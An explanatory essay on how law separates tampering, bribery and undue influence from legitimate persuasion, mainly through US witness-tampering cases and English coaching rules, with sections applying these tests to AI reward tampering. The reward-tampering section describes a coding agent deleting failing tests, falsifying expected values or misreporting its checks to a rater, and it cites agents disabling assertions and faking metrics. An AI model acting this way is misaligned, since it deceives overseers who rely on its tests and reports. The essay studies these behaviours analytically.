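# How law separates tampering, bribery and undue influence from legitimate persuasion, and whether its tests can define AI reward tampering

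## What do tampering, bribery and undue influence have in common?

Tampering, bribery and undue influence are legal names for wrongful ways of changing a decision or a record. Tampering with a witness, a document or a meter means interfering with what the witness would otherwise say or the thing would otherwise show. Bribing an official means offering something of value for an official act. Undue influence is the abuse of power or trust to obtain a contract, a gift or a place in a will. The rules on each developed separately, and no single statute covers them all. But in all three areas, legislators and courts have to separate wrongful influence from the legitimate influence people have on decisions and records all the time.

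Suppose two tenants, Ana and Ben, are each suing a landlord before the same judge. Ana's lawyer finds a precedent the judge had overlooked and argues from it in open court. Ben hands the judge an envelope of cash. Both win, and both would otherwise have lost. What Ben did cannot be wrong just because he influenced the judge or wanted to win, since both are equally true of Ana. Nor can it be wrong because the ruling in his favour was mistaken, since he may have had the better case and not trusted the judge to see it.

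The judge knew exactly what Ben's envelope was for and took it gladly. The people Ben wronged are the landlord and everybody else who relies on that judge's rulings, so a test that looks only at the person being influenced can miss the wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) roughly defines influence as persuasion if its target knows about it and meaningfully assents, coercion if the target knows about it and does not assent, and manipulation if it works at least partly out of sight. These definitions suit a salesman and a customer well enough, but they would seem to class Ben's bribe as persuasion.

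People rely on a judgment because a judge has weighed the law and the evidence, on a will because it records what the dead person wanted, and on a mileage reading because an instrument has counted the miles. Roughly, someone who tampers, bribes or exerts undue influence gets the result but interferes with the process that gives people reason to rely on it. This description assumes an answer to the hard question of what belongs to the process. For example, a brief that flatters the judge's last opinion also adds nothing to the law or the evidence, but it isn't a crime.

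### Five tests

Legal rules make the description more exact in five main ways. The labels are for sorting these ways, and statutes and judgments seldom use the labels as a set.

- A *channel test* turns on whether the influence travelled by a permitted route, whatever its content. A landlord fails it by posting the judge a perfectly sound argument and sending the tenant no copy.
- A *means test* turns on whether the influencer used a forbidden method, such as payment, threat or deception. A builder fails it by remarking to a planning officer that officers who refuse permits tend to have accidents.
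- An *intent test* turns on what the influencer aimed at or knew. Two clerks shred identical boxes of invoices, one to clear a shelf and one to keep them from an auditor, and only the clerk with the auditor in mind fails.
- An *effect test* turns on whether the resulting decision, price or reading departs from what an untainted process would have given. A grocer's scale fails it by showing 1,050 grams for a kilogram of apples, whether the grocer bent the spring or the spring merely aged.
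- A *relationship test* turns on whether one party's power over the other, or the other's trust, makes the influence suspect. A carer who controls a frail man's post, medicine and visitors comes under suspicion when he leaves her his house, even if nobody heard her ask for it.

Ben's envelope fails at least three of these tests, so we can condemn it without choosing among them. The choice matters when the tests give different results. A legislature that considered only the channel would punish the landlord's honest letter as readily as a dishonest one. If it considered only the effect, it would not punish a litigant whose bribe the judge kept and ignored.

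### Decision-makers and measurements

A decision-maker is a person or body whose judgment settles a matter, such as a juror, an official, a voter or someone making a will. A measurement is a number or record that others rely on, such as a mileage reading or a test score. Decision-makers respond to reasons, so people can legitimately try to influence them, and often do, with evidence, arguments and campaign speeches. An odometer doesn't respond to reasons, so the only proper way to raise its reading is to drive the car.

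Tests that look for payments, threats or a relationship of trust are useful when the target is a person who keeps a record, but not when it is an instrument. The effect test is much easier to apply to an instrument, because an odometer reading either matches the number of miles the car has travelled or does not. With a judge, one has to work out what the same judge would have decided without the interference, and the trial cannot be rerun to find out.

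Carroll and colleagues met this difficulty when they examined definitions of harmful influence by AI systems. They point out that comparing people before and after the influence does not work, because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing them with how they would have changed without the system is more promising, but this requires deciding what "without the system" means, and that decision involves value judgments.

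Some cases involve both a measurement and a judgment. Employers read an examination mark as a measurement, but an examiner uses judgment to decide it, so a candidate might attack it by altering the mark sheet or by bribing the examiner.

### Elements and proof

A test decides cases only once it has become part of a legal rule, and legal rules consist of elements. An element is one component of the legal definition of a crime or a civil claim. To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution must prove every element. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) illustrates this with a law against killing a federal official. The prosecution must prove a physical act (squeezing the trigger), a circumstance (the victim's office) and a result (the death), as well as the required mental state.

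The five tests match the elements of an offence fairly well. A means test usually appears as a forbidden act, a relationship test as a circumstance, an effect test as a result and an intent test as a mental state. A channel test can be an act or a circumstance, depending on the drafting. If the definition of an offence lists no result, the prosecutor can win without showing that anyone's decision changed.

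Civil claims also have elements, which the plaintiff must prove. According to the University of Texas' *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials*, a criminal case concerns a transgression against society and leads to punishment, while a civil case concerns harm to a private person or group and leads to compensation. A court may instead set aside a disputed contract or will. The same conduct can lead to both kinds of case.

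They also differ in how sure the court must be. The U.S. Supreme Court set out three standards of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a civil commitment case. An ordinary civil suit over money requires a preponderance of the evidence, which the Mississippi Bar's *The Difference Between a Civil and Criminal Case* explains as a more than 50 percent chance. The two sides share the risk of error about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts almost all the risk of error on society. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two. Some jurisdictions require it in civil fraud cases because a mistaken finding of fraud harms the defendant's reputation as well as their finances.

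The Court chose the middle standard of proof for commitment to hospital. It declined to require the criminal standard partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet it. More generally, a rule cannot be enforced if one of its elements cannot be proved to the required standard, and the element most likely to cause this problem is somebody's state of mind.

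### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". US federal law has no uniform vocabulary for it. A national commission once counted 78 different terms in the main criminal title of the federal code (Foster 2021, *Mens Rea*). Courts still dispute the meaning of "corruptly", the word that marks wrongful influence in many US offences.

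Courts often seek guidance from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute first produced in 1962. It reduces the terms to four mental states, with strict liability beneath them. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the four with customers at a rooftop restaurant after a baseball game.

| Mental state | What it means for a result | On the rooftop |
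|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A customer throws a glass at a fan of the opposing team, hoping to hit that fan |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A customer drops a glass on the crowd, almost sure that it will hit someone, though hitting someone is not the main aim |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A customer leaves a glass on the ledge, aware that it may well fall on someone, and it does |
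| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A customer leaves a glass on the ledge without seeing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen, and it falls on someone |

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so where a statute requires recklessness, proof of purpose is enough. Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. The harm need not be close to likely. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gives the example of a motorist who speeds through a crowded area and may count as reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below half.

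Strict liability ranks below all four mental states, because the prosecution need not prove any of them. Foster traces its recognition in federal law to *United States v. Balint* (1922). The defendants had sold derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the required tax form, and they argued that the government had to prove they knew the statute covered those drugs. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress meant sellers to find out at their own peril whether the statute covered what they sold. Later decisions have limited the doctrine, typically to laws that regulate harmful goods or activities and carry fairly small penalties. Even then, defendants must generally know that they are dealing with something dangerous.

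The mental state requirement applies separately to each element of an offence. Foster's example is an offence of knowingly killing a house pigeon. Under the Model Penal Code's default rule, the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew about the killing and also knew what kind of bird it was. A clerk may know that a file is going into the shredder without knowing that an auditor wants it. Motive is separate from intent, so a teacher who raises a deserving pupil's examination mark out of kindness still raises it on purpose.

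When a federal criminal statute does not mention a mental state, courts usually read one in, but only as much as they need to separate wrongful conduct from "otherwise innocent conduct". This helps explain why intent matters so much when the act itself is usually innocent, such as talking to a witness or throwing away old papers. The law must then rely mostly on mental state to identify the wrongful cases. Handing cash to a judge, by contrast, looks bad even before anyone considers the giver's state of mind.

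### Reward tampering

Developers train many AI systems by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward, and the reward process is everything that turns the system's behaviour into a score, including sensors, tests, code and human raters. Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with this process instead of doing the task it is meant to measure. Carroll and colleagues define it similarly, and include manipulating a user into giving favourable feedback. Researchers have also formally distinguished types of reward tampering.

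Reward hacking is the wider term. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, including behaviour that follows the scoring rules but misses their purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of litter it puts in a bin could empty the bin onto the floor and collect the litter again. This would be reward hacking but not tampering, because the robot exploits a bad rule without altering the counter that records its points.

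Suppose a company is training a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. The agent's task is to repair a payroll program that miscalculates overtime. Automated tests run the program on sample timesheets and compare the results with the correct pay. A human rater then reads the agent's changes and written summary and gives a grade out of ten. The reward combines the test results and the grade, so it depends on both a measurement and a decision-maker.

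The agent can raise its reward by fixing the overtime formula. It can also do so by deleting the tests that fail, replacing the correct amounts with the wrong ones the program produces, or falsely telling the rater that it checked the public holidays. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents disabled assertions (the lines of a test that check a result) and falsified intermediate metrics. The danger grows when an agent can revise the code that surrounds and runs it, because altered components stay in place for later rounds and the damage accumulates.

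Reward tampering is hard to define because the company wants the agent to affect its score. Training would be pointless otherwise. A rule against influencing the reward would forbid the agent from fixing the payroll program, just as a rule against influencing judges would forbid Ana's lawyer from speaking. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn would be useless if it had no incentive to change what the students believe.

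So the line has to run between ways of affecting the score, and some are hard to classify. Suppose one of the program's tests contains a wrong amount, and the agent corrects it. If the company had closed the test files to the agent, the correction fails a channel test but passes an effect test, because the program's tests now measure it more accurately. An intent test would need something in the agent that corresponds to an aim or to knowledge, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) caution in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that legal concepts such as intent do not necessarily suit AI systems. Or suppose the agent writes its summary so clearly and courteously that a tired rater gives a nine instead of a seven. The summary contains nothing false and reaches the rater by the route the company provided, but the code is no better.

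## When is persuading a witness a crime?

People involved in a case often try to affect what a witness will say, and usually no one objects. A defendant may ask a neighbour to come to court, remind her of the date, or point out that she has confused two cars. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes*, an archived manual page, describes the main federal tampering statute as covering conduct meant to "illegitimately affect the presentation of evidence". Illegitimate influence is hard to define. Congress addressed this partly by listing forbidden means and partly by using the word "corruptly", which it left undefined.

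### What prosecutors must prove

The central provision is section 1512(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023), which carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers intimidating, threatening, misleading or corruptly persuading another person. Section 1512(a) covers killing and physical force.

Suppose a federal grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, wants to question a bookkeeper about her employer's taxes. The employer could intimidate her by parking outside her house every night, or threaten her by saying her brother will lose his job if she talks. Falsely telling her that the hearing is canceled would be misleading conduct. Paying her not to mention a second set of books would be corrupt persuasion.

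Whichever means he uses, the employer must act knowingly and with one of the aims the statute lists. Most of these aims concern an official proceeding, such as a federal trial, a grand jury or a congressional hearing. They include influencing, delaying or preventing testimony, and getting someone to withhold or destroy documents, evade a summons or stay away from the proceeding. A further aim, which concerns investigations, is to hinder, delay or prevent someone from giving a federal officer or judge information about a possible federal crime. A creditor who threatens the bookkeeper only to collect an unpaid loan has none of these aims, so he does not violate section 1512(b).

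The prosecution need not show that the witness changed or withheld any testimony, according to *Obstruction of Justice*, a set of model jury instructions with commentary from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court one level below the Supreme Court. It is also no defence that the bookkeeper's evidence would have been inadmissible, or that she could have claimed a privilege, a legal right to withhold it. Section 1512(b) therefore has a means test and an intent test but no effect test.

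Congress defined "misleading conduct" to include knowingly false statements, deliberate omissions that mislead, forged documents and tricks, but it did not define "corruptly persuades" in this way. According to the history in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Doss* (2011), the original 1982 section covered only coercion and deception. Courts therefore held that it did not apply to a person who asked a willing friend to lie to the government, because that person had neither coerced nor deceived the friend. Congress added corrupt persuasion in 1988 to close that gap.

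### The defence for encouraging the truth

A person may try to influence testimony in order to make it more accurate. Suppose the employer hears that the bookkeeper plans to testify falsely about him, and he warns her that he will sue if she does. Section 1512(b), read literally, seems to cover him because he threatened her to influence her testimony.

Section 1512(e) gives a defendant a defence if his conduct was entirely lawful and his sole intention was to get the witness to testify truthfully. He would lose it by threatening to beat her unless she told the truth, because threatening violence is unlawful. He would also lose it if he wanted her to tell the truth about tax returns but hoped, in the same conversation, to keep her from mentioning a foreign bank account.

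This is an affirmative defence, so the defendant must prove it, but only by a preponderance of the evidence. The defendant must also raise it in time. In *United States v. Ken Liang* (2018), the Ninth Circuit judges held that Liang had waived the defence by not raising it at trial.

Section 1512(e) does not protect someone who encourages a witness to stay silent, even if the witness has a right to silence. A separate provision exempts lawyers who provide lawful, bona fide legal representation, although professional rules also govern how they prepare witnesses. If a friend, relative or accomplice has made no threat and told no lie, whether they committed a crime depends on the meaning of "corruptly".

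### Arthur Andersen's reminders

The defendant in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2005, was the accounting firm that audited Enron, an energy company whose finances were collapsing in 2001. Prosecutors charged the firm under section 1512(b) with corruptly persuading its own employees to withhold documents from official proceedings and to alter them. Section 1512(c), which Congress added in 2002, covers people who destroy documents themselves.

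In August 2001 Enron's chief executive resigned, a senior accountant at the company warned of coming scandals, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened an informal investigation. On October 9 Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer at Andersen, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day Michael Odom, a partner, urged 89 employees at a training meeting, ten of them from the Enron team, to follow the firm's document retention policy. He added that if they destroyed something under the policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great".

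In an October 12 email, Temple suggested another reminder. On October 19 Enron sent Andersen a copy of an SEC letter requesting documents, and on October 20 Temple told everyone on a conference call to make sure to follow the policy. David Duncan, who led the Enron team, repeated the message on October 23. Staff then destroyed large amounts of paper and electronic material. They received the order to stop on November 9, a day after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena.

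On their face, these messages only asked people to follow an existing policy, but that policy forbade destroying related information when litigation was threatened. Duncan also picked up a document with the words "smoking gun" on it and began to destroy it in front of a colleague, saying the firm didn't need it.

Under the standard jury instruction in that region, people acted "corruptly" only if they were dishonest, knew what they were doing and specifically aimed to "subvert or undermine" a proceeding's integrity. The trial judge removed "dishonestly" and added "impede" to "subvert or undermine" because the prosecutors insisted on both changes. The judge also told the jurors that they could convict even if Andersen had honestly and sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. The jurors reported that they were deadlocked after seven days, and convicted after three more.

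The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that persuasion is innocuous in itself, and that even persuading someone to withhold information from the government is not inherently malign. His examples were a mother who suggests that her son invoke his right against self-incrimination, a wife who persuades her husband not to disclose marital confidences, and a lawyer who persuades a client to withhold privileged documents from the tax authorities. All three intend to keep information from the government, and all three impede it in the dictionary sense of getting in its way, so the definition given to Andersen's jury would have covered them.

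Rehnquist found the missing limit in the words "knowingly" and "corruptly" taken together. "Knowingly" suggests awareness, and "corruptly" suggests something wrongful, immoral, depraved or evil. He concluded that only people conscious of wrongdoing can knowingly and corruptly persuade. The government had argued that "knowingly" did not apply to "corruptly persuades" because Congress was unlikely to have written such an inelegant phrase, but Rehnquist replied that experience had given the Court no reason to share that doubt.

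The Court sent the case back because the jury instructions were faulty, but it did not clear Andersen. A properly instructed jury might well have convicted on the same evidence, given Temple's note and the terms of the policy. Someone who is conscious of wrongdoing must be doing something wrong, but the opinion does not settle whether the wrong lies in the method of persuasion, the persuader's aim, or what the other person ends up doing. Rehnquist expressly declined to explore the outer limits of this requirement.

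### A proceeding in view

The Supreme Court also faulted the instructions for leading jurors to think they need not connect the shredding with any particular proceeding. The government defended them by citing a clause in section 1512 under which a proceeding need not be pending or about to begin at the time of the offence. Rehnquist accepted this, but held that the defendant must at least foresee the proceeding. A manager who tells staff to shred documents under a retention policy, with no particular proceeding in mind, does not knowingly and corruptly persuade them.

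He relied on *United States v. Aguilar* (1995). Aguilar had lied to an FBI agent, and prosecutors charged him with obstructing a grand jury under section 1503, an older and more general statute. But they had shown only that the agent might testify before the grand jury. The Court required a "nexus", or link, between the act and the proceeding, and held that a defendant who does not know his actions are likely to affect the proceeding lacks the intent to obstruct it.

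Companies adopt document retention policies partly to keep information from other people, including the government, and Rehnquist accepted that this is common and normally lawful. The manager of a firm that deletes all email after 90 days may be glad that no future investigator will read it. She has a more culpable state of mind if she learns that the SEC is asking about events in March and then reminds everyone to delete the email from March.

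The Third Circuit has since applied the link requirement to every part of section 1512 that concerns official proceedings. Under the part about investigations, the prosecution need only show a reasonable likelihood that the information would otherwise have reached a federal officer.

### Asking an accomplice to stay silent

The courts of appeals disagreed about the meaning of "corruptly persuades" both before and after 2005. The dispute is easiest to follow in the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. William Farrell* (1997), because the judges divided over a single set of facts.

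Farrell drove a truck for a plant that turned meat scraps into non-food products. He took cuts of meat out of the scrap and sold them for 50 cents a pound to a shop called Bachetti Brothers, which ground them up and sold them to the public as hamburger. Government investigators filmed a delivery. Farrell then told the shop's manager, Louis Bachetti, that they would be all right if they "stuck together", and later warned that if Bachetti informed on him he would inform on Bachetti. The trial judge found that this was not intimidation. He nevertheless convicted Farrell of trying to corruptly persuade Bachetti to withhold information. (Bachetti cooperated with the investigators anyway, but an attempt is enough.)

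Bachetti could not have described the sales without incriminating himself, so he had a right to silence under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. According to the trial judge's findings, Farrell had urged him to do something lawful.

The Third Circuit noted that "corruptly" might refer to the means of persuasion (such as a bribe), the conduct being urged (such as perjury) or the persuader's purpose. Some courts have adopted the last reading. In *United States v. Thompson* (1996), the Second Circuit held that a persuader acts corruptly if an improper purpose motivates the persuasion. Thompson had urged co-conspirators to testify falsely, so he would probably have lost under any of the three readings. In *United States v. Shotts* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit took the same approach to a defence lawyer with a bail bond business, who had tried to persuade his secretary not to talk to the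 FBI.

The Second Circuit went further in *United States of America v. Peter Gotti* (2006). As the Ninth Circuit describes that decision, a defendant can violate section 1512 merely by suggesting that a co-conspirator invoke the Fifth Amendment, if the aim is to keep the co-conspirator from implicating the defendant. On this reading, Farrell would be guilty because he wanted Bachetti's silence for his own protection.

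Judge Levin Campbell, who dissented in Farrell's case, made the best argument for that result. He argued that Bachetti's right to silence existed to protect Bachetti and gave Farrell no right to recruit that silence for himself. Campbell cited an earlier Second Circuit ruling that a person's lawful silence cannot protect someone who criminally induced it. He also relied on Senator Joseph Biden, who had led the drafting of the 1988 act's criminal provisions. Biden had said that the amendment was meant to give witnesses the same protection from non-coercive influence as section 1503, where courts had long read "corruptly" to mean "with an improper purpose".

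The majority replied that this reading makes "corruptly" redundant. Section 1512(b) already requires an intent to hinder investigators or affect testimony. If that intent is what makes the purpose improper, everyone who satisfies the rest of the section automatically acts corruptly. Section 1503 is different, because without "corruptly" it would have no mental element. The majority therefore required something more culpable than trying to discourage disclosure. It was confident that offering a bribe or urging a lie would qualify, because the House committee behind the amendment had cited a case that involved both. It added that, under the rule of lenity, any remaining ambiguity should favour the defendant. On the majority's reading, Farrell is not guilty of corruptly persuading Bachetti to keep quiet.

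Campbell argued that "corruptly" would not be redundant, because it would still exclude people who intend to hinder an investigation but whose purpose is not improper. Examples are a mother who urges her son to stay silent for his own sake and a newspaper that attacks a prosecutor for going too far. Campbell thought Farrell differed from them because he acted out of self-interest.

This does keep the word from being redundant, but it doesn't settle whether self-interest is the right test. The Ninth Circuit faced that question in the case of Juan Doss, who was in custody on charges of sex trafficking of children. He wrote to his wife urging her to refuse to testify against him, and told her that husbands and wives sometimes have to make sacrifices for each other. His motive was at least as selfish as Farrell's. But a wife may lawfully decline to testify against her husband, and the Supreme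 Court had recently used a spouse's request as an example of innocent persuasion. The Ninth Circuit reversed his conviction over the letter, holding that asking a spouse to use the privilege is not corrupt without some further wrong, such as coercion, bribery or a request to lie.

The government had argued that a request can be "not inherently malign" and still be corrupt on a particular occasion, if the spouse makes it out of self-interest and with consciousness of wrongdoing. That is a fair reading of the Supreme Court's words, but in practice jurors would have to decide whether a husband wanted his wife's silence for his own sake or for hers, when most husbands would probably want it for both reasons.

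The narrower reading therefore seems better, but it allows two criminals to encourage each other's silence, which is an effective way to defeat an investigation. The Third Circuit also did not decide what happens when the witness has no privilege, since society then has a right to what the witness knows. Shotts might have lost in the Third Circuit too, if his secretary had no right of her own to keep quiet.

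### Urging a lie

Every federal appeals court that has considered the question agrees that persuading a witness to lie to investigators violates section 1512(b), even if the persuader is polite. Farrell had planned to tell the investigators that he took the meat for his dogs, and he wanted Bachetti to say the same, so on appeal the Third Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Farrell had tried to persuade Bachetti to lie. If so, the judge could reinstate the guilty verdict.

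Doss lost on a similar point. In a prison van, he told a girl who was due to testify that nobody has to testify, and he kept repeating that it was all "Broham", her former pimp. The Ninth Circuit upheld that conviction because jurors could infer that he wanted her to blame Broham falsely.

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Edwards* (2017) suggests that a court cannot tell whether someone urged a witness to lie without considering the persuader's state of mind. Edwards, a customs officer in Chicago, had introduced her Mongolian cousin to a friend, Michael Rosel. The two married in 2003 and divorced within a year. In January 2013, investigators who suspected a sham marriage had Rosel call Edwards twice on a recorded line. She repeatedly advised him to say that the couple had met at a party, dated, married and split up. When he said the truth was that they had married to prevent a deportation,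 she did not agree and told him to keep it simple.

At trial Rosel testified that Edwards knew the marriage was a sham. Edwards testified that she had believed the relationship was real, though she admitted asking Rosel to marry her cousin so that the cousin could stay in the country legally. Her recorded words could be either advice to a friend to answer truthfully and briefly or a request that he lie to federal agents, depending on whether she believed what she was telling him to say.

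The trial judge, Richard Posner, thought the standard jury instructions had too much jargon. "No one knows what 'corruptly' means", he told the lawyers, and he left the word out. The jury had to find only that Edwards deliberately tried to persuade Rosel to interfere with the investigation, intending to keep information about an offence from a federal officer, and it convicted her.

The Seventh Circuit vacated Edwards's tampering convictions and allowed the government to retry her. Under Posner's instructions, jurors could have convicted her even if they believed all of her testimony. The court held that a judge may rewrite a standard instruction or write a new one, but may not drop an element of the crime because it is hard to explain. It did not need to choose between the two readings of "corruptly" because Posner had given the jury neither. In a footnote, though, it found the improper-purpose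 standard hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's emphasis on dishonesty and conscious wrongdoing.

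## How far may a lawyer prepare a witness?

Lawyers often tell witnesses to keep their answers simple, as Edwards told Rosel. The federal tampering statute exempts genuine legal representation, so the limits on what lawyers may say to witnesses come mostly from professional rules. American and English rules both forbid lawyers to ask a witness to lie, but they differ on how much a lawyer may help an honest witness testify well.

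Suppose Maria saw a forklift hit a colleague in a warehouse and will testify for him. She says the forklift "came out of nowhere", and his lawyer worries that the other side will mock her. An American lawyer may ask what she means and suggest she say that she first saw it when it was six feet away, if that is true. An English barrister (a lawyer who argues cases in court) is not allowed to tell her how to phrase it.

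### The American duty to prepare

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct that the states adapt. Its ethics committee considers witness preparation part of a lawyer's duty of competence and warns in *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (Formal Opinion 508, 2023) that failing to prepare a witness would often be a violation.

Maria's lawyer may remind her that she will be under oath, suggest what to wear, and tell her to answer only the question asked. The lawyer may also discuss the substance of her evidence. This includes showing her the warehouse's safety log to refresh her memory, telling her what other witnesses will probably say and discussing her account in light of their testimony, and going over the likely cross-examination.

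The main limit is that a lawyer may not advise or help a witness to testify falsely. One Georgia lawyer lost his licence for instructing six witnesses to say that a fictitious "David Thompson" was a child's father. The falsehood need not concern the events in dispute. For example, it is unethical for a lawyer to tell a witness to "downplay" how often they met to prepare.

The committee opens with a scene from the television series *Deadwood*, in which a lawyer visits Jack McCall, who has shot Wild Bill Hickok in front of a saloon full of people. The lawyer asks whether Hickok ever killed a relative of McCall's, possibly a brother in Abilene. McCall thinks about this brother, and the lawyer smiles, pats him on the knee and leaves. This is coaching because the lawyer is offering McCall a story to tell, even though he only asks questions. A lawyer who had heard a rumour about a dead brother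 might properly ask the same ones.

The committee similarly allows a lawyer to tell Maria that "I do not recall" is an acceptable answer if it is true, but not to tell her "the less you recall the better". It treats the second remark as equivalent to telling her to state something false, because it encourages her to deny remembering things she does remember. Either remark might lead her to say she does not recall, but only the second gives her a reason to say so when it is untrue.

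How far a lawyer may script truthful testimony remains unsettled. A California disciplinary judge found that a prosecutor had "tampered with the heart of" a pathologist's testimony through extensive coaching. A federal court in Illinois, however, decided that preparing witnesses with written questions and answers was not prohibited coaching.

### Paying for the truth

A lawyer may not pay an ordinary witness for the substance of her testimony, even if it is truthful. Most states allow reasonable compensation for her time and expenses, provided it does not depend on what she says.

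A Nevada lawyer offered a witness $7,000 for his "honest testimony" in support of certain facts, and warned him about perjury if he testified the other way. The lawyer was suspended. Calling the testimony honest made no difference, because the offer was for one version of events. A witness with $7,000 at stake has a reason to give that version whether or not it is true, and the lawyer may not know whether it is. This rule tests the means the lawyer uses, and it is stricter than the rule on persuasion, because a lawyer may urge a witness to tell the truth but may not pay him to do so.

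The rule also covers indirect payments. In a case about hip implants, a lawyer presented two expert witnesses as unpaid, but had secretly given $10,000 to one expert's old school before the trial. The experts received $65,000 afterwards, and an appeals court gave the losing side relief from the judgment. Paying a witness to stay away is worse. A Washington lawyer was disbarred after giving a victim $3,000 and a one-way bus ticket to Oklahoma.

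### Help during testimony

Maria's lawyer may go through the likely questions with her before she testifies, but may not nod to signal the right answer while she is testifying. The American Bar Association gives winks, whispers, passed notes and kicks under the table as classic examples of improper influence. Another is the "speaking objection", in which a lawyer pretends to object to a question in order to tell the witness how to answer it.

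Remote proceedings make it easier for lawyers to feed answers to witnesses. During one remote deposition (sworn questioning before trial), opposing counsel overheard a lawyer giving his client an answer, then reviewed the recording and found 50 more instances. The judge removed the lawyer from the case. A Florida lawyer texted answers to a witness, denied it, kept texting, and accidentally sent some of the texts to the opposing lawyer.

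These rules amount to a channel test, because they depend on how the lawyer's advice reaches the witness. A hidden signal during testimony is improper even if the same advice would have been proper a day earlier and the answer is true. Listeners take the answer as the witness's own, and opposing counsel cannot challenge a signal that nobody else sees. A lawyer may openly ask a witness to correct an obvious slip. Whether a lawyer may talk to a witness during a break is less clear, because no ethics rule expressly forbids it but judges sometimes do.

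English judges are no more tolerant of secret help, as the High Court's *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026) shows. Laimonas Jakstys was one of two claimants in a dispute over who owned a property company. He testified through an interpreter in January 2026 and paused for a long time before answering. Opposing counsel heard interference from around him, and he turned out to be wearing smart glasses. Soon after he took them off, a voice could be heard from the phone in his jacket.

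Jakstys denied receiving answers and suggested that the voice was ChatGPT. His call log showed several calls that day to "abra kadabra", a contact he said was a taxi driver. The last was three minutes before he was due in the witness box. Judge Agnello found that someone had been coaching him through the glasses, but did not need to decide who. She rejected all his evidence, partly because of the glasses and partly because other people had evidently prepared his written statements. The defendants won, and according to *High Court*, a Legal Futures news report on the case, the judge also awarded them costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous than the usual one.

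### The English ban on coaching

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005). In February 2002 a violent disturbance broke out at the Yarl's Wood immigration detention centre, and fire destroyed half the building. The prosecution relied heavily on evidence from custody officers who worked for Group 4, the company that ran the centre. Before the trial, Group 4's solicitors arranged training for some of these officers. The training included a mock exercise with what the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) call a "disarming similarity" to the real facts.

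The trial judge told the jurors that the training was improper and let them weigh the evidence. They convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions but said that witness training for criminal trials is prohibited, whichever side arranges it.

Lord Justice Judge's reasons, which the Court of Appeal quotes at length in *R v FGD* (2026), apply even when everyone involved is honest. A dishonest witness will quickly work out how to improve his story, but an honest one may also change the emphasis of his account to fit what he thinks is a more accurate or better remembered version. He may sense, even unconsciously, which parts of his evidence are "not quite what is required of him". This can happen even if the trainer knows nothing about the case.

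English law does allow familiarisation, which means explaining how a trial works. The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005), which the barristers' professional body last reviewed in November 2025, lets a barrister describe the courtroom and advise a witness to speak slowly, keep answers short and say so if she cannot remember. Maria could even practise being cross-examined, perhaps about an invented burglary, provided the exercise did not resemble her own case or risk giving her evidence a "specious quality". In *Regina v Salisbury* (2004), a judge approved of a course that had avoided anything resembling the facts of the case.

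In a civil case, a barrister may still help to draft Maria's written statement, as far as possible in her own words. The barrister may also show her evidence that conflicts with her account, warn her that a court may find part of the account hard to accept, and discuss its weaknesses. Rehearsing questions with her or suggesting the "right" answers would be coaching. The Bar Council knows of no decision that applies *Momodou* directly to civil cases, but it advises barristers to assume that *Momodou*'s general principles apply. The professional rule against rehearsing or coaching witnesses has no exception for civil cases.

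Some barristers are also qualified in New York. The English regulator has informally indicated that it would not normally enforce its rules against them when they act as New York attorneys, unless the witness may also testify in England or Wales.

### What suggestion does to memory

Experiments support the worry about honest witnesses. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One of the five was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. One group filled in a form, another answered a chatbot that only asked the questions, and the third answered a chatbot that also agreed with their answers and elaborated on them.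 A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later.

| Questioning after the video | False memories at once (share of the five details) | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who used the agreeing chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, at least at first. The two groups did not differ in their confidence in true memories. Chan and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of eight studies, with 423 participants, in which researchers tried to implant memories of whole events. About 30 percent of participants formed a false memory, and another 23 percent accepted the event to some extent.

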